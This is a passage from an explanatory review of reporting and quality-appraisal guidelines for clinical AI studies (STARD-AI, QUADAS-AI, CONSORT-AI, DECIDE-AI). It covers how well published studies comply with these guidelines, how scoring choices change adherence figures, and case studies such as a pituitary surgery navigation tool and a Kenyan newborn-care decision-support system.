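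Under STARD-AI, authors state whether the data came from routine care, a collection made for the study or an open repository (item 11), and how the researchers divided them (item 15b). Developers usually fit the system on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions and keep a test set for the final evaluation. "Validation" here has a weaker meaning than either of those in the TRIPOD literature, because the developers use the results to change the system. Under item 25, which is also reworded, authors describe the patients in each set and technical characteristics of the data.

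Item 28 may be the most useful of the additions. Authors report whether the target condition is distributed in their data as expected in the population the system is meant for, which readers need to know to redo the prevalence calculation. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies*, a 2025 study from one Norwegian university hospital, reports this well. It discloses that the researchers deliberately included far more biopsies with serious precancerous changes than a hospital would normally see, and warns that the predictive values would be lower at a prevalence of 5–10%. It adds that even the sensitivity and specificity describe performance on an enriched sample and aren't estimates of the gain in routine care.

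The items on the reference standard are mostly the same as in 2015, but they matter more for AI because the system often learns from the same kind of label that researchers later use to score it. In the Norwegian study, one pathologist annotated much of the material for training and validation and also took part as a reader. If she tends to judge borderline biopsies one way, the system may have learnt the same tendency. Item 12, which covers who did the labelling and with what experience, lets readers spot this risk.

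A reference standard can be wrong even when the labelling is skilled. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression for identifying prevalent self-reported physician-diagnosed chronic lung disease* describes a model for postmenopausal women in which, as the title indicates, a woman had the disease if she reported that a doctor had diagnosed it. A woman with undiagnosed disease counts as healthy, so if the model flags her, the researchers score a correct answer as an error, as happens when an AI benchmark has a wrong answer key. Items 17a and 17b cover a different problem, whether the people applying each test knew the result of the other, which matters because a pathologist who has seen the AI's answer will probably agree with it more often.

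**Cut-offs.** The lung disease study also shows why readers need item 15c. The researchers set the cut-off at a risk of 9.81%, the prevalence in the American cohort used to build the model. With the same cut-off in a Chinese hospital, where 17% of the women had the disease, the model found only 36.9% of the cases. Referring every woman for further tests would have scored better on a measure that weighs cases found against false alarms. The researchers call this spectrum bias. That seems only partly right, since women with symptoms in a hospital ought to be easier to detect. The model predicted too few cases there, with 2.8 observed for each one expected, so many women with the disease fell below a cut-off chosen for a different population.

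STARD-AI is weaker on subgroups than TRIPOD+AI, which requires results for key subgroups. Item 21 asks for "any analyses" of how accuracy varies, and item 23 for assessments of errors, bias and fairness "if undertaken", so a team that never checked has nothing to report. The same is true of variation between hospitals under TRIPOD+AI. Items 26a and 26b give readers some help. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in people who have it, and specificity on what other conditions people without it have. Item 26a covers the first distribution and item 26b the second, so a reader who sees mostly advanced cancers under 26a can expect lower sensitivity in early disease, even if the study never tested it.

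Items 33 and 34, which cover the discussion section, keep their 2015 wording. Authors discuss the study's limitations, including generalisability, and then its implications for practice, including the intended use. Bossuyt and colleagues say they added these items "to prevent jumping to unwarranted conclusions", and that authors should draw conclusions with the targeted application in mind. This is closer to a rule about the scope of claims than anything in TRIPOD+AI. However, the rule is in the explanation, and the items only name topics to discuss, so an author can satisfy them and still recommend the system for every hospital.

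### How far authors comply

More than 300 journals endorse STARD, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*. Endorsement hasn't achieved much. Bossuyt and colleagues report that papers included an average of 1.4 more STARD items after the first version appeared in 2003.

Reviews of compliance with STARD 2015 cover diagnostic tests in general, so they provide context for AI studies but don't measure how well those studies comply. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* found that 114 studies in European Radiology reported an average of 15.9 out of 29 items, rising from 15.1 in 2015 to 16.3 in 2019. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found 19.7 out of 30 in 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, only five of which cited STARD in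 their methods. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* found 11.5 out of 34 in 106 studies of depression questionnaires.

Depression researchers may not be so much worse at reporting than radiologists, because differences in scoring strictness probably account for a good part of the gap. The depression reviewers could score an item as partially reported, and they gave 85% of studies that score for structured abstracts. The ultrasound reviewers passed 99% of their studies on the same item.

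The results for individual items are more informative. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use STARD* compares papers in the journal Radiology from 2015 with papers from 2019, when authors had to use the checklist. The share that reported whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 56% to 93%. Every paper in both years described the test's intended use, but the share that fully reported the setting, location and dates of the study rose only from 56% to 63%.

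Much less research covers AI studies. In *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) scored AI studies on the separate STARD list for abstracts, so their results can't show what the full papers contained. STARD-AI is barely a year old, and too few papers have been scored against it to judge how well authors follow it.

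Authors' own declarations that they followed STARD-AI are weak evidence that they did. *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma, Brain Metastasis* and lymphoma (2022) states that its authors selected and followed STARD-AI, but the final checklist did not appear until 2025. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* (2026) declares adherence to the "core principles" of STARD-AI, and its compliance statement mentions balanced groups of 25 patients with each of two liver cancers. Balanced groups are convenient for building a model, but they fix the prevalence at 50%, so the positive predictive value listed among the study's measures holds only for a clinic where the two cancers are equally common. Item 28 is meant to reveal this kind of mismatch.

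Another team filled in the STARD-AI form for a study but left nine of its 48 lines blank, including those on sample size, bias and fairness, the protocol, and the availability of data and code. A blank could mean "not applicable" or "not done", and the form doesn't distinguish between the two.

Some researchers seem unaware that the STARD-AI checklist is finished. The April 2026 review of ovarian cancer detection describes it as still in preparation, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 guide for sonographers, in effect does the same. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026) says that the checklist's length may deter authors and that it lacks detailed instructions for them.

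### QUADAS-AI

QUADAS-2 is the counterpart of PROBAST for diagnostic tests in general. Reviewers use it to rate the risk of bias in four areas: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. They also rate whether the first three fit their own question. Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024) argue that QUADAS-2 doesn't address the particular problems of AI systems, and they set out a plan for an AI version, QUADAS-AI, in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*.

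Papers disagree about whether QUADAS-AI is finished. *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty*, a 2025 review, rejected it as an immature draft and used QUADAS-2. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection*, published in January 2026, rated its studies with QUADAS-AI and described it as an established consensus tool. Six months later, *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability* still listed it as in development. Readers who see a study rated at low risk of bias "according to QUADAS-AI" should therefore check the review's appendix for the questions the reviewers answered.

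## CONSORT-AI: randomised trials of AI

A system can classify scans accurately and still do little for patients. Suppose 100 people at a hospital have a disease and a program flags 90 of them. Doctors working alone would find 80 of those 90, so the program adds only 10. If the doctors dismiss half of the extra alerts as false alarms, five more people get treatment. If the treatment prevents a serious complication in one person out of five, a program with 90% sensitivity has prevented a complication in one of the 100 patients. It may also have sent some healthy people for tests they didn't need.

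A diagnostic accuracy study measures how often a system's results are correct. In a randomised trial, researchers follow patients to see how their health changes, and compare those whose care includes the system with those whose care does not. Because chance decides who joins which group, the groups differ on average only in whether their care includes the system. If the difference in outcomes is larger than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute it to the system and the way people used it.

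A trial can support a claim about an AI system's effect only relative to what the comparison group received. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) found that 18 of 19 trials compared the system with usual care. Usual care leaves less room for improvement in a clinic with a specialist on site, so the same software could make no difference there but help in a clinic without one.

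The claim also depends on which outcome the researchers chose. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. Thirteen of them tested software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen while a doctor examines the gut with a camera. In the bowel, researchers usually judge such software by how often the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Showing that doctors find more adenomas doesn't by itself show that fewer people die of bowel cancer, because many adenomas never become cancerous.

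Randomisation makes the comparison within a trial fair, but the participants may still differ from patients elsewhere. Of the 65 trials, 39 took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 186 participants.

### How CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI came about

In May 2019, the developers of CONSORT-AI searched the main US trial registry and found 316 registered trials of AI, but only seven had published results they could learn from. With help from the literature and outside experts, they drew up 29 candidate items, which 103 people rated in the first Delphi round. In January 2020, 31 people met for two days to vote on the items, and an item needed 80% support to be included. The 14 items that passed are a supplement to CONSORT 2010, which has 25 items, or 37 if lettered parts are counted separately.

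The same group wrote SPIRIT-AI, the checklist for trial protocols, at the same time. Its 15 AI items are almost the same as those in CONSORT-AI, but they apply to a planned trial and include an extra item on existing evidence for the system.

### Patients who qualify and scans that don't

CONSORT-AI calls for trial reports to state the AI system's intended use in the title or abstract (item 1a,b ii), and to explain in the introduction where it fits in a patient's care and who is meant to use it (item 2a i). As with diagnostic tests, evidence about a system in one role is of little use for judging it in another, so a trial of software that supports a doctor's decision is weak evidence for letting it replace the doctor. The intended use can change over time, so the report should record what it was during the trial.

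As in STARD-AI, authors give separate eligibility criteria for participants (item 4a i) and for input data (item 4a ii), which is the data the system needs to work, such as a mammogram or a set of blood results. The explanation published with the checklist gives the example of a patient who meets the criterion of being able to lie flat for a CT scan, but whose scan is too poor for the AI system to use. Authors should report this as an exclusion based on input data, and state who judged the scan, when and how.

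Whether researchers check the scans before or after randomisation matters a great deal. If they check before, they exclude patients without knowing which group those patients would have joined, so the comparison stays fair, but the result holds only for people with usable scans.

Excluding patients after randomisation can make an ineffective program appear to work. Suppose a program has no effect, and 50 patients die in each of two groups of 500. In the AI group, 50 patients have unusable scans because they were too ill to keep still, and 15 of them die. If the researchers leave those 50 out, the death rate in the AI group falls from 10% to 7.8% (35 of 450), while the rate in the other group stays at 10%. Under CONSORT-AI, such patients count as exclusions from the analysis, which authors must report with reasons under one of the CONSORT 2010 items.

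Item 5 (iii) covers poor or missing input during the trial. Authors should report how much data was missing, how they dealt with it and whether this changed the patient's care. They should give the same information for the comparison group where relevant, since a blurred scan also hampers a radiologist. Only 77% of the meeting voted for the first wording, and the item passed with 97% after a long discussion and a rewrite. It still overlaps with item 4a (ii), and Martindale and colleagues' assessors sometimes disagreed about which of the two a paper was addressing.

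### The version, the site and the people

Authors can satisfy item 5 (i) by stating which version of the algorithm they used. According to the explanation, they should also state whether the earlier studies that justified the trial used the same version, and whether the version changed during the trial. If the developers update the software halfway through a two-year trial, the result averages the effects of two versions.

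Some AI systems keep learning from new data, so they have no fixed version to report. CONSORT-AI's developers discussed these systems at length but left them out of the guideline because they knew of no tangible examples in healthcare in 2020.

Under item 4b, authors describe how they fitted the system into each site, including any need for special hardware, a particular manufacturer's scanner or a cloud connection. They should also describe any retraining on local data. If each hospital trains its own model, as with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, a trial in three hospitals in effect tests three models.

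Several items cover the role of the people who use the system. Someone may have to choose the system's input, for example by marking a region on a microscope slide or picking a clip from a video. Trial reports describe this step, and the expertise it requires, under item 5 (iv). If a pathologist with 20 years' experience chose every region, the trial doesn't show how well the system works when a trainee chooses them. Without these details, readers also can't tell whether a mistake came from the system or from someone who didn't follow the instructions.

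Authors then specify the system's output (item 5 v) and explain how it contributed to decisions (item 5 vi). CONSORT-AI gives the example of a program that estimates the probability of skin cancer, with surgeons removing the lesion if the probability is above 80%. A different threshold would change which lesions are removed and perhaps the trial's result, even with the same software. Authors should also report where practice departed from the plan. If doctors ignored half the alerts, the trial measured the system's effect at that level of use, which may be what a hospital manager wants to know.

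Under item 19, authors describe the results of any analysis of performance errors or explain why they didn't do one. This is stricter than the optional items on errors and variation in STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI. A trial's main result is an average, so a system could help most patients while repeatedly failing a few, such as those whose scans come from one type of machine. An error analysis helps show which patients the system is safe for. CONSORT-AI's developers also wanted researchers to compare error rates across groups of patients, but they put this in the statement's discussion, not in the item.

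Item 19 is easier to apply to some systems than others. Seven of the 65 trials tested chatbots, for purposes such as mental health support and exercise coaching. It is much less clear what counts as an error in a conversation about someone's anxiety than in a program's search for growths in the bowel.

### What authors may conclude

CONSORT-AI adds no item for the discussion section. Its developers thought the CONSORT 2010 items on limitations, generalisability and interpretation were sufficient for AI trials. This is a little surprising, because their explanation of item 4b warns that AI systems may not work as well outside the environment in which they were developed. To address this, they asked authors to describe the site, but left readers to work out what the description implies for other sites.

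Authors seem to discuss generalisability even when they omit the details that would make the discussion useful. *Quality of reporting of randomised controlled trials of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Shahzad and colleagues, 2022) scored 42 trials, and all of them satisfied the item on generalisability. But 27 didn't report the algorithm's version, and 27 didn't report eligibility criteria for input data. Shahzad and colleagues took the perfect score to mean that all the trial authors were promising generalisable findings. That may be too harsh, because authors can also satisfy the item by warning that their results might not hold elsewhere.

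Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, replaced CONSORT 2010 with a new list of 30 items and told authors to stop using the old one. They moved generalisability from its own item into item 30, on limitations, which also covers bias, imprecision and multiple analyses. Authors may now be more inclined to treat generalisability as a weakness to admit. But because it is now one word in a longer item, a generous assessor could pass a paper that discusses only bias.

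Item 29 of CONSORT 2025 requires an "interpretation consistent with results, balancing benefits and harms". This comes closer to a rule about conclusions than the discussion items in TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI, because an assessor has to compare the conclusion with the results, not just check that a topic is mentioned. But the item doesn't mention setting or version. If a trial found that a system reduced deaths in one hospital and its authors concluded that the system reduces deaths, some assessors would call that consistent with the results.

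Three other items in the new list help readers judge the scope of a trial's claims, whether or not the trial tests AI. Authors report the type and location of the sites (item 11), the eligibility criteria for sites and for the staff who deliver the treatment (item 12b), and how people actually delivered it (item 24a). For example, if a trial admitted only hospitals with a dedicated AI support team, authors should report this under item 12b.

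Hopewell and colleagues plan to work with the leaders of the various CONSORT extensions to align them with the 2025 list, and recommend using the existing versions in the meantime. They give no timetable, and CONSORT-AI isn't among the extensions they name, so it isn't clear when it will be updated. CONSORT-AI's item numbers also no longer match the main checklist. Its six items on the intervention are numbered 5 because the intervention was item 5 in CONSORT 2010. In CONSORT 2025 the intervention is item 13, and item 5 covers funding and conflicts of interest.

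### Why one review finds 70% and another 90%

Shahzad and colleagues found that the median trial fully reported 30 of 43 items, or 70%, while Martindale and colleagues found a median of 90%. At least part of the gap comes from the scoring. Better reporting after the guideline's release may also have contributed, since most of the trials in the earlier review came out before CONSORT-AI was widely available, and Martindale and colleagues excluded trials submitted before it existed.

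In the earlier review, five of the 43 items were each inapplicable to more than 85% of the trials. They include items on changing the methods or outcomes after a trial has started, which most researchers never do. A trial to which none of the five applied could score at most 38. If its paper reported 30 items, it would cover 70% of the full list but 79% of the applicable items. Martindale and colleagues counted inapplicable items as satisfied, so they would score the same trial 35 out of 43, or 81%.

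The reviews also used different checklists. Martindale and colleagues scored the 14 AI items and the 37 from CONSORT 2010 separately, for a total of 51. Shahzad and colleagues merged AI items with the older items they extend, for a total of 43. Their item 19 combined the older requirement to report harms with the new one on error analysis. Only four trials reported it fully, and another 11 reported it in part.

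Zhong and colleagues scored only the 14 AI items, as yes or no, in 19 primary care trials and judged 65% of them adequately reported. The closest figure in Martindale and colleagues' review is a median of 86% for the AI items alone. The table compares the three reviews item by item.

| CONSORT-AI item | Shahzad and colleagues (42 trials) | Martindale and colleagues (65 trials) | Zhong and colleagues (19 trials) |
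|---|---|---|---|
| 1a,b (ii): intended use in title or abstract | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4a (i): eligibility of participants | 93% | 98% | 95% |
| 4a (ii): eligibility of input data | 36% | 74% | 26% |
| 4b: integration at the site | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| 5 (i): algorithm version | 36% | 20% | 63% |
| 5 (iii): poor-quality or missing input | 14% | 63% | 11% |
| 5 (iv): human handling of input | 88% | 97% | 79% |
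| 5 (vi): how output contributed to decisions | 74% | 100% | 74% |
| 19: error analysis | 10% (with harms) | 77% | 11% |
| 25: access to the system or its code | 24% (with funding) | 42% | 16% |

The reviews agree on the easy items, finding that authors nearly always state what the system is for and which patients they enrolled. They disagree most about the items on poor-quality input and error analysis, which an assessor could easily judge not to apply.

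A made-up example shows how much this could change a figure. Suppose an assessor checks 65 trials for one item and decides that it doesn't apply to 40, that 5 report it and that 20 leave it out. Adherence is 69% if "not applicable" counts as satisfied, 20% (5 of 25) if those 40 trials are excluded, and 8% if they count as failures. Readers can't tell from the 63% and 77% in the table how many of the trials reported anything. Zhong and colleagues' low figures could instead understate adherence, because a yes-or-no scale has no option for items that don't apply to a trial.

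A paper can also score highly while omitting the items that matter for scope. In Martindale and colleagues' review, the five lowest-scoring AI items were version, access, poor-quality input, input eligibility and error analysis. A paper that omitted all five but satisfied every other item would score 46 out of 51 (90%), the same as the median.

The 20% figure for reporting the software version is probably the most reliable of the low figures, because all software has a version, so assessors had little reason to mark the item as not applicable. In about 52 of the 65 trials, readers couldn't tell which version produced the result. A hospital manager offered version 4 of a product couldn't tell whether the trial in the brochure tested that version or version 1.

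Zhong and colleagues found a much higher figure, 63%, but this is 12 trials out of 19, and the confidence interval runs from 38% to 84%. Eight of the 19 used language models, and perhaps authors who named a commercial model got credit for stating its version. (A 2026 review covers trials of generative AI separately.)

Protocols have the same gaps. Zhong and colleagues also scored 21 protocols on SPIRIT-AI. Only two gave eligibility criteria for input data, two explained how the researchers would handle poor-quality input, and five included a plan for analysing errors. If researchers haven't set a minimum scan quality in advance, they can choose one after seeing which patients did badly. Readers often have no protocol to check, since only 31% of the papers in Martindale and colleagues' review gave the location of the full protocol.

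Few authors seem to have consulted CONSORT-AI. Only 10 of the 65 trials reported using it, and 41 mentioned no reporting guideline. The 10 had a median score of 96%, compared with 84% for the 41, but researchers who seek out a specialised checklist may already be careful reporters. The trials appeared in 52 journals: two required CONSORT-AI, one recommended it, and 28 required CONSORT 2010. Only two trials appeared in journals that required CONSORT-AI. Both scored 100%, but two trials are too few to show that the requirement made a difference.

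Several of Martindale's fellow reviewers had helped write CONSORT-AI. They know what each item means, which should make their scoring more accurate, but they might also be inclined to see their own guideline as workable. Another team could usefully score some of the same papers.

### Scoring trials with language models

Scoring dozens of papers by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried to automate it. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six versions of GPT and Claude the text of 41 trials and had them judge whether each one reported 11 of the CONSORT-AI items. The trials had already been scored by hand for a 2022 review, so Luo and colleagues could compare the models' answers with those scores. According to Olsen, in *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning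 tools*, that review found no trial that fully adhered to CONSORT-AI.

The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the earlier reviewers on 86.5% of the judgements, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, on 61.9%. These percentages measure agreement, so they can't go alongside the adherence figures in the table. If a model and the reviewers both found that a trial omitted an item, the model's score increased.

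Luo and colleagues also scored the trials themselves, and the best model's agreement fell to 81.6% when measured against their scores. The two sets of human scores agreed with a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans also disagreed fairly often, so some of a model's apparent errors may be the reviewers' mistakes.

The models did worst on the eligibility of input data, where they agreed with the reviewers 48.8% of the time on average, about the same as chance. For one trial, GPT-4 gave the requirement that patients be between 18 and 65, when the correct answer was a minimum image resolution. CONSORT-AI splits item 4a to separate these two kinds of criteria, those for patients and those for input data.

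Version reporting caused trouble for a different reason. Many papers gave the algorithm's development date instead of a version number, and the models didn't count this as reporting the version. Luo and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the models, although they consider a date less precise than a version number. A strict human assessor might well reject a date too. Differences in judgement like this could explain some of the spread between 20% and 63% in the table.

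Luo and colleagues recommend using language models for four items: intended use, how researchers acquired the input, what the system's output was, and how it contributed to decisions. In Martindale and colleagues' review, 97% to 100% of trials satisfied these items. If the 41 trials in Luo's study were similar, a program that answered "reported" every time would have agreed with the reviewers almost perfectly on all four. Newer models may well do better than those tested in April 2024, but to find out, researchers would need to test them on items that authors often leave out.

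## DECIDE-AI: early evaluation in live clinical use

Before researchers enrol hundreds of patients in a randomised trial of an AI system, they need to know whether it runs reliably on a ward and whether staff can use it, which they can't learn from laboratory tests. *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, a 2026 preprint, describes a program that labels anatomy on live video while surgeons remove tumours from the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. In an earlier test on still images, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*, people marked the anatomy more accurately with the AI's help, scoring 77.5% on a measure of overlap, compared with 70.7% without it. In the operating theatre, a recurring reboot bug stopped the program from running in two of the first six cases.

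DECIDE-AI is a checklist only for early, small, live evaluations of systems that inform or advise a person who makes the decision (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). In a live evaluation, the decisions affect patients' care, which excludes shadow mode, where the system runs on real cases but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. Unlike the other clinical checklists, DECIDE-AI covers a stage of evaluation, and researchers can use it with any study design.

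A study can cite DECIDE-AI without being a live evaluation. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, used it to report on software that analysed video during three gallbladder operations by four surgeons. The researchers hid the software's predictions from the surgeons so that it couldn't influence the operations, which is shadow mode by Vasey and colleagues' definition. The software never malfunctioned, and the study shows that it can keep up with live video in an operating theatre, but not whether surgeons would operate better with it.

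### What a small live study can support

Vasey and colleagues compare the evaluation of AI with the phases of drug trials and the stages of IDEAL, a framework for evaluating new surgical techniques.

| Purpose | Drugs | Surgery (IDEAL) | AI | AI guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and offline testing | Preclinical | Stage 0 | Computer tests, then shadow mode | TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI |
| Safety and usefulness at small scale | Phases 1 and 2 | Stages 1, 2a and 2b | Early live evaluation | DECIDE-AI |
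| Safety and effectiveness at large scale | Phase 3 | Stage 3 | Comparative trial | CONSORT-AI |
| Monitoring after release | Phase 4 | Stage 4 | Monitoring | None |

A drug company that has finished phase 2 can say that its drug looks safe and promising enough for a larger trial, but not yet that the drug works. A small live study of an AI system supports a similarly limited claim, however well the researchers ran it.

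The limit comes partly from small samples. If a system harms one patient in 50, a study of 20 patients still has a 67% chance of seeing no harm, so "no adverse events" is weak evidence of safety. The pituitary surgeons got their program running in four operations, saw no adverse events and concluded that the study demonstrates "feasibility, safety". But even if the program harmed one patient in four, there would be about a 32% chance of no harm in four operations. The surgeons also showed its output on a second monitor as a teaching aid, so the result is little evidence about the risks of relying on it to guide an operation. Their plans are more modest than their conclusion, since according to The Pituitary Foundation they will next involve more surgical teams at the same hospital and then move to several hospitals.

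Vasey and colleagues made comparison groups optional because small studies usually have too few patients and users to establish that one way of working is better than another.

### How the experts agreed on the items

The developers began with 54 candidate items. In the first Delphi round, 123 people rated each item's importance from 1 to 9, and 138 took part in the second. Altogether, 151 experts from 18 countries contributed, including clinicians, engineers, regulators and patient representatives, although Europe and especially the UK were overrepresented. In June 2021, 16 of the experts met online over three days to vote on the items, each of which needed 80% support to be included. Another 16 people then commented on the draft.

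The 17 AI-specific items split into 28 subitems. The 10 generic items, such as those on objectives and conflicts of interest, would suit almost any study. The group left out users' ability to interpret the system's output and their trust in it, though many people consider both important. Trust affects how much a system influences decisions, and it changes as people gain experience. But the field has no accepted way to measure interpretability or trust, and Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus process tends to exclude anything still in dispute.

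### Patients, users and a changing system

Item 1 requires the title to identify the study as an early clinical evaluation. This usefully limits the claim, because even someone who reads only the title learns that the evidence is preliminary. Item 2 requires authors to describe the condition, the current standard of care, the intended patients and users, the system's planned place in care and its intended effect.

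After long debate, the experts decided that the people who use the system are also participants in the study. Authors therefore report how they recruited both patients and users, with eligibility criteria for each (items 3a and 3b), and describe both groups (items 9a and 9b). Patient numbers alone can make a study look more informative than it is. If four doctors treat 400 patients with a system's help, the study has data on the software from 400 patients but data on how doctors use it from only four doctors. If all four are enthusiasts who volunteered, the result may not hold for their colleagues.

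**Training and implementation.** Authors report how they trained the users (item 3c), since a system that works after two days of training may not work in a hospital that offers a ten-minute video. They also report where the evaluation took place (5a), and when in the workflow people used the system and who made the final decision (5b). The results include how often people used the system and whether they used it as intended (10a), and whether it changed the workflow (10b).

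**Changes during the study.** Part of the purpose of an early evaluation, unlike a large trial, is to find out what to change. DECIDE-AI therefore permits changes but has authors report when and why they made each one, and what happened to the outcomes afterwards (item 11). Between operations, the pituitary team added more structures, including the carotid arteries, to the display, expanded the training data and upgraded the hardware's firmware. Because of these improvements, the four successful operations did not all use the same version of the system.

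**Agreement between user and system.** Item 12 covers how often users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice, and whether it changed their minds. An agreement rate alone is hard to interpret. Suppose doctors follow 90 of 100 recommendations. If they had already reached the same decision in 80 of those 90 cases, the system influenced only 10, and if its advice was wrong in four of the 10, it did harm in four cases and good in six.

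**Errors and safety.** Authors explain how they defined and looked for errors (item 6a) and harm (6b), and report what they found (13a and 13b). Errors can come from the AI's recommendations, the software or hardware around it, or the users. For each kind, authors give the rate, the apparent cause, whether anyone could correct it and its possible effect on patients. The reboot bug in the pituitary study would count as an error, although the model made no mistake. In the discussion, authors say what the results indicate about safety (item 16).

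**Human factors** is the study of how people interact with equipment and their surroundings, and it is routine in aviation. Under DECIDE-AI, authors describe their human factors methods (item 7), how usable people found the system (14a) and how users' performance changed with practice (14b). If nurses need 30 cases to become quick with a system, researchers who start a trial on the nurses' first day with it will underestimate what it can do. Some experts worried that this was too much for a single paper. Vasey and colleagues replied that authors who didn't study how users learn can satisfy item 14b by saying so and explaining why.

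### Whether item 15 constrains the conclusion

Under item 15, authors discuss "whether the results obtained support the intended use of the AI system". This is more direct than the discussion items in TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, which only list topics. CONSORT-AI adds no discussion items. Authors have to compare their results with the intended use they described in the introduction, and they may conclude that the results do not support it.

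DECIDE-AI's item on intended use is stronger than it first appears, because the glossary defines the term to include the condition, the patients, the users, the environment and the way the system works. An author who follows this definition has to consider most of the elements of a claim's scope. Without it, she could easily overlook them, because the checklist never mentions generalisability and its item on limitations is only an instruction to discuss the study's strengths and limitations.

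But the item only requires a discussion, so a team could satisfy it by writing that its results from six patients support routine use. The interpretation item in CONSORT 2025 is firmer. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies. All six discussed support for the intended use, but only one described its users, and none reported whether any errors had occurred.

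### A newborn-care system in Kenya

*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) follows DECIDE-AI in reporting a live evaluation of AIFYA, a tablet-based system. AIFYA uses a version of GPT-4 adapted to Kenya's national protocols for newborn care. A nurse or clinical officer enters a baby's details, and AIFYA produces a checklist of recommendations with links to the relevant pages of the protocols. The user must acknowledge, modify or reject each recommendation.

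The researchers ran AIFYA in public hospitals in rural Bungoma County from September 2024 to June 2025. Two neonatologists (specialists in newborn care) independently rated 118 of its recommendations, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 75% correct, 15% partly correct and 10% incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. The citations were more reliable, with 96% supporting the recommendation. In a set of 40 difficult dosing and fluid cases, most of the discrepancies involved adjusting for the weight of extremely premature babies.

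| DECIDE-AI subject | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| Patients (3a, 9a) | 532 newborns, 452 of them at one hospital |
| Users (3b, 9b) | 50 trained health workers, with characteristics of the 33 who answered a survey |
| Training (3c) | Two-day workshop and a test with a pass mark of 80% |
| Changes to the system (11) | Dosing rules refined after the expert review, with no date given |
| Agreement (12) | No count of accepted, modified or rejected recommendations |
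| Errors and harm (13a, 13b) | Incorrect recommendations in the reviewed sample, but no count of malfunctions or harm |
| Usability and learning (14a, 14b) | 92% of surveyed users found it useful; no learning curve |

The missing data on user agreement is the most frustrating gap, because AIFYA automatically logged how users responded to its recommendations. About 10% of the reviewed recommendations were potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines, and the paper doesn't show whether the nurses caught them. That rate also can't be generalized to all 532 babies, because the researchers deliberately chose cases with complete information, and a busy ward will produce incomplete records. Even basic details are inconsistent. The paper breaks the cases down by three hospitals but elsewhere mentions two sites or four, and the abstract gives 550 cases.

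Kuria and colleagues conclude that the system is feasible in routine newborn care and ready for controlled trials, which is about what a study at this stage can support. They had no control group, so they don't claim that AIFYA caused the 5% monthly rise in the odds of adherence to the protocols. The training included a refresher on the same protocols, which could have produced the rise by itself.

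The paper goes further in its discussion, which says the findings highlight AIFYA's "feasibility, safety, and acceptability", although the abstract says that future trials should evaluate its safety. The paper also describes adoption as high without saying how many newborns the hospitals treated in those ten months. If they treated 600, staff used AIFYA for nearly every baby, but if they treated 6,000, staff used it for fewer than one in ten.

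### How far authors comply

*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, published between 2020 and 2023, against DECIDE-AI. On average, the studies satisfied 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific subitems (44.6% overall). None reported how the researchers trained users or defined errors, how often people used the system, or anything about human factors.

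These figures probably understate how well authors reported their studies. The reviewers checked for informed consent to decide which studies were live, but researchers can also obtain consent to collect scans for a laboratory test. Several titles, such as one comparing "different machine learning classifiers", suggest that some of the studies were laboratory tests. A study in which no doctor used the system has no users to train or describe, yet the reviewers scored every subitem as reported or not reported. Nine of the 28 subitems concern users, so a study without users that satisfied 8.5 subitems, about the average, would score 30% on the full list but 45% on the 19 subitems that could apply.

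Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by including only studies that tested a system on patients in a clinical setting and compared it with a control group or usual care. The six studies they included met a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. However, three of the six were randomised and the largest had 2,536 patients, so some were well past the early stage that DECIDE-AI covers. The review still shows why the items on use matter. In one hospital, only a quarter of the intensive care doctors said they regularly used the software. If such a study finds no benefit, the reason may be that the software doesn't help or that doctors ignored it.

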